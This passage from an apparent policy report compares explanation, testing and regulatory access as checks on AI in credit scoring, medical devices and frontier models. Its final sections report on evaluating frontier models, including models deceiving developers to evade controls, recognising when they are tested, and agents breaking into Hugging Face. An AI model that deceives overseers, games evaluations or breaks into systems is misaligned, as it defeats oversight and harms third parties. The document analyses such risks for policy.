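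The CFPB followed with Circular 2023-03, on reasons that are vague or don't fit. Regulation B includes a sample form that lists common reasons, and some lenders were simply choosing the closest one. The problem predates AI. In 1983 a federal appeals court faulted General Motors' finance arm for telling a car buyer only that his credit references were insufficient. The CFPB now applied the same principle to models that use unusual data. If an algorithm rejects applicants because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not comply, even if the lender sees profession as a sign of future income. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, it should probably name the type of establishment or goods rather than just "purchasing history". In a 2008 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already alleged that the card company CompuCredit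 reduced credit lines for customers who used pawn shops and nightclubs.

In May 2025 the CFPB, under an acting director appointed by President Trump, withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gives general reasons: the agency wants guidance only where it reduces the burden on companies, it is cutting back enforcement, and nobody should have been relying on non-binding documents. The notice makes no specific objection to either circular and calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

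The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal could not change. Lenders must still give specific and accurate principal reasons, and neither the Act nor the regulation makes an exception for complicated technology. A lender that cannot identify its reasons therefore still breaks the law every time it refuses someone. Lenders have gained more room on validation. The regulation allows "various methods" of selecting reasons, and a lender can now argue that a standard attribution tool is one of them and that it need not offer further proof. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which supports consumers' lawyers, argues that many of the withdrawn documents remain useful in court. But a judge would have to find the circular's reasoning persuasive, and the applicant would first need some sign that the letter was wrong.

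### What refusal letters cannot show about groups

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a lender, which refuses 200 of the men and 300 of the women. Most of the refusal letters give length of residence as a reason, and all 500 are accurate. Someone who collected every letter could count the refused women, but couldn't work out their refusal rate without knowing how many women applied. Outside mortgages, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race or sex, so even the lender has to estimate how many women applied and how many it refused.

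Until recently, federal rules dealt with this through the "effects test", or disparate impact. If a neutral practice disproportionately harmed one group, the lender had to show that it served a legitimate business need that could not reasonably be met by less harmful means. The lender in this example might have shown that long residence predicts repayment, and the women might have replied that cash-flow data from applicants' bank accounts predict it just as well, with a smaller gap between the sexes.

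A CFPB rule of April 22, 2026 removed the effects test from Regulation B. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* reports that the test had been in the regulation since 1977. The regulation now states that ECOA does not prohibit neutral practices unless a lender designs or applies a neutral criterion as a proxy, intending to help or harm a protected group. If the hidden employer rule in the loan example favored men, women could have challenged it under the old test, whatever its origin. They would now need to prove that someone meant to favor men, so a programmer who only wanted to help a friend would not have broken the amended regulation.

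The CFPB justifies the change by the wording of the Act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims where a law refers to the consequences of an action as well as to the actor's state of mind, but ECOA only forbids lenders to "discriminate" on a prohibited basis. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) defends the rule as a return to the text. NCLC replies that Congress modeled the ban on employment law, which the Supreme Court had interpreted in 1971 to allow claims based on effects, and that regulators of both parties read ECOA the same way for decades.

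The National Fair Housing Alliance and other plaintiffs sued in May 2026 but did not ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on July 21. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. It expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the CFPB may well win there. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second suit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed in October.

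The April rule did not change the notice duty. NCLC lists adverse action notices, the legal name for these letters, among the parts of Regulation B that have not changed, and the CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002* mentions no change to them. According to the same page, on May 1, 2026, the CFPB dropped reasons for denial from the data it will collect on small-business loans. Each refused business still gets its reasons, but regulators will not receive them in a form that lets them compare groups.

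Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the FTC has also stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. But the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Disparate-impact claims also remain available under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, as Cooley notes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

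In July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew the circulars, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's scoring used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company automatically refused applicants without at least a green card. It also alleged that Earnest gave some refused applicants inaccurate reasons. The case shows that a state may enforce the notice duty when the CFPB does not. But accurate reasons would not have revealed the effect of the college variable, which investigators could find only by examining the model and its results across many applicants.

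Colorado will require more of banks from January 1, 2027. They must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Like the EU's duty to identify the data used, this could reveal the employer field, but only for one person at a time. *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every AI refusal. The audits would add more, since Regulation B already guarantees the explanation in principle.

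### Whether a readable model would do as well

Lenders would have less need to validate post hoc explanations if they used models they could read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that if an explanation matched a complex model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation therefore has to be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong for one applicant in ten, a tenth of refused applicants could get false reasons, with no way to tell. An inherently interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation itself.

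The joint loss in the earlier example limits this argument a little. A lender that could read that rule in its model would still have to decide how to express it in a list of separate factors. But it could write "missed payments combined with a recent move" without needing software to guess.

Rudin calls the usual objection, that readable models predict less well, a myth for data in which each column already means something, such as income or the number of missed payments. The argument for readable models is therefore much stronger in credit than in medical imaging, where a single pixel means nothing. Accuracy matters to applicants as well as lenders, because a lender with a less accurate model will refuse more people who would have repaid.

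In 2018 FICO released data on home equity credit lines and invited researchers to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead. Rudin and Radin later reported that deep neural networks and classical statistical models differed in accuracy by less than 1% on these data (*Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, 2019).

Broader comparisons give mixed results on whether readable models predict as well as complex ones. *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Lessmann et al., 2015) tested 41 methods on eight sets of credit data and found that several complex ones beat logistic regression, the industry's standard readable method. Newer readable models have narrowed the gap. They fit a separate curve for each input and add up the results, so income can matter a great deal up to €30,000 and hardly at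 all above €80,000. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compared seven models of this type with seven common alternatives on twenty data sets, few of them about credit, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) reported that a large pretrained network, which can't be read the way a set of curves can, outperformed the best earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

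Lenders' own results are hard to interpret. In 2019 the CFPB published figures from the online lender Upstart, whose model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest rates 16% lower. But Upstart's model used data that the traditional model lacked, such as applicants' education, and a readable model could use those data too.

The evidence supports Rudin's main point that a lender should not assume it needs a black box, but it does not show that readable models are as accurate as black boxes for every lender. Even a small gap can matter at scale, since an error rate half a percentage point higher means 5,000 more mistakes per million applications. Both of Rudin's policy proposals allow for such a gap. The stronger one would bar a black box from high-stakes use when a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a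 black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This would take a lender little extra work, since it already has the data and would only need to fit a second model. Regulation B requires no such comparison, so a lender can keep a black box without finding out how much accuracy, if any, it adds.

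## The case that proof of performance matters more than explanation: medical devices

After a medical device assesses a patient's eye, a specialist can examine the same eye to check the result. Lenders can't check their refusals this way, because they never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. If the device is right about nearly every eye, patients may reasonably care less about how it reaches its answers.

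One such device, IDx-DR, screens people with diabetes for damage to the retina. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System*, tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites. It flagged 87.2% of those who had more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those who did not (its specificity). In April 2018 it became the first AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

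### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that doctors have long relied on results they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Structural engineers understand the relevant forces well enough to explain why a bridge will stand, but medical knowledge of causes is much patchier, so a good trial is often more reliable than the theory behind the treatment.

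Plausible theories have also hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this belief was false.

London adds that doctors are black boxes too. They constantly adjust treatment for patients who differ from those in the trials, and often nobody can tell what they based the adjustment on or whether another doctor would have made the same one. Preferring simpler models also harms patients if those models are less accurate. If a readable model caught 82% of diseased eyes where a black box caught 87%, it would miss 500 more people in every 10,000 who have the disease. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless some benefit offsets such losses.

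Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to create justified trust or reduce bias when a doctor is deciding about one patient. Their main example is the heat map, a feature attribution that colors the areas of an image with the most influence on the output. Suppose software labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia and the map highlights part of one lung. The doctor sees a cloudy patch there and assumes that the software responded to it. But the same area also includes the edge of the heart and textures that no radiologist would consider, and the map doesn't show which of these mattered.

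Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes Babic and colleagues, who call the result of explainable AI "ersatz understanding" because people believe they understand the black box better when they don't. Ghassemi and her colleagues would rather have developers test models thoroughly, including at hospitals that had no part in building them. They think explanation methods are more useful to developers and auditors, who can look for patterns across many cases.

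### What a trial can miss

A trial's figures describe the people in it. Suppose 240 of every 1,000 patients have the eye disease, close to the share in the IDx-DR trial. The software would flag 209 of them and 71 of the 760 healthy patients, so a flagged patient has a 75% chance of having the disease. In a clinic where only 100 in 1,000 have it, the software would flag 87 of them and 84 healthy patients, and the chance falls to 51%. A doctor can work this out without any explanation of the software, but needs its sensitivity and specificity and a rough idea of how common the disease is locally.

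Sensitivity and specificity can also change from one hospital to another. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a tool that hundreds of US hospitals were using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Among 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, the tool missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis. Its developer, Epic, had reported considerably better performance. The researchers found the problem by running a better test, so the case supports stronger testing more than it supports explanation.

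A pneumonia case is harder to reconcile with London's view. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was among the most accurate models. But a readable set of rules, trained on the same records, included the rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Patients with asthma had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers decided against using the network because it had probably learned the same pattern.

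Suppose 3% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 10% would die at home, while 6% of the hospital's other patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records will predict 3% for asthma patients and rank them as lower risk. If researchers test the model on more records from the same hospital, that prediction will be correct. It becomes wrong only when doctors act on it and send these patients home.

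London replies that the model correctly predicted deaths under standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision. He wants regulators to restrict each system to the task for which its maker has proved it accurate, and he wants prospective trials against standard care before doctors use it. Such a trial would have exposed the problem, but possibly only after some asthma patients had died, whereas reading the rules exposed it without risk to anyone. The readable model that Caruana's team then built was also about as accurate as the black boxes they compared it with, so the loss of accuracy that London worries about was close to zero on these data, though it may be larger for images.

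The comparison with drugs has another weakness. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a new scanner or a different way of recording symptoms can change the data an AI device receives, so that its earlier test results no longer show how well it works. Clinicians then need some way to notice when the device can't assess a case reliably. IDx-DR rejects poor-quality photographs, but a sharp photograph may show a disease that its developers never trained it to find.

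Explanations might help here, but more in some cases than in others. If a heat map for pneumonia highlights a metal marker at the edge of the X-ray, the doctor has good reason to distrust the result, but the doctor learns much less if it highlights a lung. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept many of the criticisms of explainable AI but argue that clinical validation alone cannot keep people in control of these tools.

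### What the FDA asks a maker to show

US regulators have mostly favored testing over explanation. Most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older device doesn't have to use AI, as long as the AI in the new one raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. New types of device and the riskiest devices go through more demanding procedures.

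Under the FDA's (2025) draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, makers of AI devices should tell the agency what goes into the device and what comes out, who will use it and with what training, and how much of the clinical work it automates. They should also provide objective evidence that the device does its intended task consistently, and evaluate whether it works similarly well for patients of different sexes, ages and ethnic groups. The FDA reserves the term "validation" for this evidence, because AI developers often use the word for tuning a model during training. Makers can also submit a plan for future updates, which lets the FDA authorize the changes in advance.

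The FDA acknowledges that many models are opaque and that the correlations they use may not match any plausible biological mechanism. It does not exclude such models, but treats their opacity as a reason to give users better information and look harder for bias. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalizing this draft guidance is one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October.

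The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency had already agreed on what users should be told. Their *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) defines transparency as how well appropriate information about a device reaches the people who need it. That information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, *when available*, its logic, or how it reached a result. Explainability is narrower and covers only how well a person can understand that logic when it is explained to them. A device can therefore be transparent without being explainable if its users know what it is for and how well it works.

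The three regulators ask makers to fit the information to the audience and to when it is needed. The audiences include patients, clinicians, administrators and those who pay for care. The regulators also suggest showing on-screen warnings at the step where a mistake is likely. For IDx-DR, the person taking the photograph would need to know when to retake it, and a clinic deciding whether to buy the device would need to know who took part in the trial. The patient would need to know that a clear result does not rule out other eye diseases.

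Generative AI makes performance harder to prove, because a tool that writes free text doesn't have a single sensitivity figure. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on devices that use generative AI. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency is considering competence tests inspired partly by how clinicians earn their credentials. This fits London's view, since the people who examine doctors don't need to know how a candidate's brain works. But an exam samples only a small part of medicine. Examiners trust it because people who answer the sampled questions correctly usually know the related material too, and it isn't clear that this holds for a language model.

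### How much of the proof doctors can see

The argument for testing depends on whether makers have done the tests and doctors can see the results. The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorizes. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* uses these summaries to study the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024, a record number. Fewer than a fifth of the devices had complete published figures for sensitivity and specificity. Only 15.5% of the summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity, and 16.7% of the devices had a reported plan for future updates.

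Studies covering more years report similar results. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. Makers reported clinical performance studies for only slightly more than half of them, and very few of those studies were randomized. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no description of the study population's demographics for 95.5% of devices and no assessment of bias for 91.3%.

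The FDA may have seen data that the summaries leave out, so these figures don't show that its reviewers approved devices without enough evidence. But doctors can't do the calculation in the eye-screening example without the sensitivity and specificity. For most of the 2024 devices, a doctor who relied on the public summary would have had neither an explanation of the result nor the full evidence that is supposed to replace it. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) suggest that more paperwork may not help by itself. They hypothesize that a summary can be full of technical detail and still give readers little help in judging whether a device is fair, though they say this still needs testing.

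### When an explanation replaces the FDA's review

US law does let an explanation replace an official review in one area. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, so its maker doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it. To qualify, the software must work from medical information such as lab results or published studies, must not analyze images or signals such as a heart tracing, and must advise professionals, not patients. It must also be meant to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

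The FDA's current guidance on this exception, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), includes two examples that differ mainly in what the doctor is shown. In both, the software searches a database of clinical studies and uses the patient's diagnosis and demographic details to rank treatments.

| | Cancer drugs | Depression treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Patient information used | Shown to the doctor | Shown to the doctor |
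| Full reports of the studies | Available | Not available |
| Studies that best match the patient | Identified | Not identified |
| Warnings from the product labels | Shown | Not shown |
| Status | Not a device | Device |

The FDA also recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the software, and a notice when expected information about the patient is missing. It expects enough background to be available even when the software is complex or secret. But the doctor doesn't need to follow the software's calculation. An oncologist can read the trials behind the top-ranked drug and decide whether they justify using it. A refused credit applicant, by contrast, has no outside evidence to consult and depends on the lender's account being faithful.

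The oncologist still can't see whether the software gives the top drug extra points because its manufacturer paid, since the cited trials may support the drug anyway. In a similar case, the US Justice Department announced a $145 million settlement in January 2020 with Practice Fusion, a seller of patient-record software that had taken kickbacks from an opioid company in exchange for alerts designed to increase prescriptions. Doctors could have compared the alerts with medical guidelines, but the alerts did not disclose who had paid for them. An investigator with access to the company's records would have found the payment much more easily, as with the employer rule in the loan formula.

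The exception doesn't cover urgent decisions. The FDA reasons that people under time pressure rely more on automated advice, and that a doctor facing a possible stroke has no time to read studies. A sepsis alarm therefore counts as a device even if it comes with an excellent explanation. Lack of time is only part of the problem, because experiments have found that clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice even when they have an explanation.

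The FDA loosened its interpretation on January 6, 2026. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists, among the main changes from the 2022 version, more leeway for software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, software can suggest one specific antibiotic or estimate a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble. Software that makes predictions for the next 24 hours remains under FDA oversight.

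Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA made these changes without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The commissioner at the time said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The FDA reissued the guidance on January 29 with a small correction, removing leftover wording about urgent decisions from the condition on supporting professionals. The agency now considers urgency mainly when assessing whether a doctor can review the basis of the advice.

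The change makes that review more important. A doctor who sees five ranked drugs can compare them, but one who sees a single drug has only the stated basis for deciding whether to disagree. Because the FDA doesn't review the software before it is sold, the maker usually decides whether that basis is good enough.

### What Europe asks of AI devices

European law has no equivalent exception. In the 2017 *Snitem* case, the CJEU held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to check prescriptions for drug interactions and excessive doses. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug interaction alerts among the functions that can be exempt from device regulation.

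The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires device makers to support their claims with clinical evidence. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally also needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that checks products before sale. The regulation requires information about a device's performance and remaining risks, but not an explanation of each result.

The AI Act adds to these duties. Developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. They must also design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for overreliance and override them. The instructions must describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", which leaves about as much room for opaque models as the "when available" in the 2024 principles.

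The device industry's trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), wanted lawmakers to apply the AI requirements through existing device law instead of through this second set of rules. In the May 2026 deal on the Digital Omnibus, lawmakers exempted some industrial AI but not medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that devices must therefore meet both sets of rules, although the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to them from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027.

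Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, says makers can still go through a single combined assessment. But it warns that its members may need a new official designation to carry out these assessments, and that lawmakers let almost two years go largely unused before preparing for this. If too few bodies are designated in time, the extra year may not be enough.

None of this gives patients much direct access to explanations. Most AI devices are high-risk because they are products that need certification, but Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only for the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. A patient given low priority in an emergency department with the help of an AI system may therefore be able to ask the hospital for an explanation, but the Act gives no such right to a patient whose tumor an AI device missed on a scan. The GDPR could help if a device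 made a significant decision on its own, or if the doctor drew on its output as strongly as the bank drew on SCHUFA's score.

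## The case that regulators need evidence they can check

The company that makes a medical device usually runs its own trials and writes up the results, and it earns more if the device looks good. A regulator therefore has reason to want evidence it can check, even though the company's results may well be right. The regulator needs records of how the company built the device, test results detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, and access to the device itself.

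In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognized an official emissions test and cut pollution during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. The official results were real, but measured only how the cars behaved during a test.

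Most developers won't cheat like this, but honest ones can be wrong about their own products. Epic reported much better performance for its sepsis tool than outside researchers found.

Explanations of single decisions don't help a regulator much either. In the loan example, one application in 10,000 contained the word that added 200 points. A regulator that read truthful explanations of 1,000 randomly chosen decisions would have about a 10% chance of seeing even one application with the word. It would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance, and someone would still have to notice it. Its chances would be worse if it read only explanations of refusals, because most people with the word get the loan.

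### What the AI Act lets authorities see

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, apply from December 2, 2027. For most uses listed in Annex III, the developer certifies its own compliance and no outside body examines the system before it goes on sale. Authorities therefore depend on the developer's paperwork and on what they can inspect later.

According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, developers must write technical documentation before they sell the system, and it must give authorities what they need to assess compliance. The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system optimizes for, where the training data came from, and how the developer tested for discriminatory effects. Test reports must be dated and signed by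 the person responsible, which makes them harder to rewrite after something goes wrong. Smaller companies can use a simplified form.

This documentation is still the developer's own account. If the lender's programmer forgot the line about the employer field, an honest description of the formula would leave it out.

Deployers get less information than authorities do. Under the Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must state how accurate the system is and what could make it less accurate. They must report its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". They must describe features for explaining outputs only if the system has them, and the article doesn't clearly require the developer to add any.

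The Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to notice malfunctions, override its outputs and stop it. This ability is hard to verify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares simple checklists, which may miss failures, with experiments, which cost more and depend on the setting. A checklist can confirm that a loan officer has a button for overruling the score. To test whether the officer uses it when a score is wrong, an authority could slip 100 files with wrong scores into the officer's work and count how many the officer overrules.

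The Commission's *Article 74* gives authorities their strongest powers. Where relevant and necessary for their work, they get full access to the documentation and the data the developer used to train, validate and test the system. They can rerun a test on the same data and compare the result with the signed report. EU product law also lets authorities obtain products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74 lets them do this remotely. An authority could buy access to a scoring system as an ordinary customer and submit invented applications. For systems that banks use, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor, which already has experience with credit models.

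An authority can request source code only as a last resort. It must make a reasoned request, show that it needs the code to assess compliance, and have found the other checks insufficient. The code would reveal the employer rule immediately, but an authority that has seen no sign of a problem will struggle to justify asking for it.

With a neural network, the code might not help much. It shows how the layers connect, but what the network learned is in its parameters, which Article 74 doesn't mention. Annex VII does give notified bodies access to the trained model and its parameters when they certify a system, under similar last-resort conditions. An authority that wanted the same access to a credit model would probably have to rely on its general power to inspect a product's embedded software.

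### When the deployer doesn't have the evidence

Article 86 puts the duty to explain a decision on the deployer, who may know little about how the system reached its output. Suppose an employer rents a screening tool from a software firm, which built it on another company's language model. The tool rejects a candidate in March, the model's developer updates the model in April, and the candidate asks for an explanation in May.

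The employer has the application and the score. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies tend to record only the inputs and outputs of an AI service. They often don't log which version of the model ran, what instructions and documents it received, or which cutoffs applied. Running the application again in May would explain only what the new model does. The employer can still tell the candidate that the tool ranked them too low for an interview, which may be enough for Article 86, but it can't say why the tool did so.

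The problem gets worse with AI agents, which take many steps and use other software. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists poor audit trails among the failures that prevent anyone from reconstructing what an agent did.

The Act's recitals, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, say that an authority should be able to ask the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, for help if it can't get information about the underlying general-purpose model. An employer in the same position has only its contract with the software firm. It can demand version records and change logs when it buys the tool, but a small employer may have to accept the firm's standard terms.

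### What frontier developers must show

The most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, come under separate rules. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must run evaluations that include adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

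The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to the model, including its source code. These enforcement powers start on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act also expressly allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, a power it does not expressly give to the authorities that supervise high-risk systems.

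A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs say they expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way.

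According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the Code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must describe how each risk could arise and test for it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes a requirement that evaluations minimize "under-elicitation and model deception". Under-elicitation happens when a test fails to show what a model can do, for example because the tester gave the model too little time or the wrong tools.

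The Code also requires evaluations by independent outsiders. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers, but it doesn't give the state a right to inspect a model. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025,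 and it takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU: AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Risk framework, evaluations, and a model report for the AI Office | Published risk framework and model reports | Much the same as California |
| Outside evaluators | Required by the Code, with two exceptions | Developers must disclose how far they used them | Much the same as California |
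| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Written reasoning | Outside evaluators get access after release | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Interpretability | No duty to use it | No duty to use it | No duty to use it |

The Code goes furthest on written reasoning, the text a model produces while working toward an answer. Under the Code, developers should let outside evaluators read this text where it exists, and transparency into this reasoning is mentioned as an example of an emerging safety measure. But the Code doesn't prohibit developers from training models in ways that make the reasoning less readable.

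California law requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But developers can only report deception they have noticed, and the law lets them choose how to look for it.

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a leaked draft bill by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as a variation on another federal proposal, the Frontier Act. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to critics that the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than California passed. Even if it did, a federal law that displaced SB 53 could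 end the requirement for developers to publish evidence they must publish now.

### How much access outsiders need

Evaluators usually have only black-box access to a model, meaning they can send it prompts and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is too little. With white-box access, an evaluator can also examine the model's internal activity, retrain it, and calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output. That calculation lets the evaluator search systematically for a prompt that causes a failure instead of guessing. Retraining can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

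They also wanted evaluators to have "outside-the-box access" to the training methods, data and internal test results. An evaluator with the lender's change log might find the employer rule without running the formula.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds an argument about timing. Evaluators have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release, when the company may already have used earlier versions internally for months. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo, which tests models for deception, says that testing just before release could not have caught the problem that led to this, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that some risks depend on the company's own monitoring, and that models may recognize when they are being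 tested. A language model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's software had to be written to do so.

Developers object that access creates risks. Anyone who copies a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards, and each outside evaluator could give thieves another way to get them. During the drafting of the EU Code, companies also complained that its demands for evaluators' access, time and computing power went far beyond normal practice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

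The security objection is a good reason not to hand out copies of the parameters, but evaluators can instead work through a restricted interface or on the company's own machines, as Casper and colleagues suggested. The secrecy objection applies mainly to publication. Regulators routinely handle trade secrets, and the AI Act requires them to keep such information confidential. In CK's case, the CJEU let companies withhold secrets from the affected person but not from the authority judging the dispute.

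Even with access to a model's internals, a regulator may not get evidence it can use. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found both partly right, but their methods were too different for a direct comparison. Interpretability researchers don't yet have shared rules for auditing a finding, as accountants do for auditing a balance sheet. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop them, starting with basic checks such as whether a method also "finds" a mechanism in a random network.

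### Evaluators inside the companies

Some companies now let evaluators work on their premises. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the access included the models' raw written reasoning. In September, after the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

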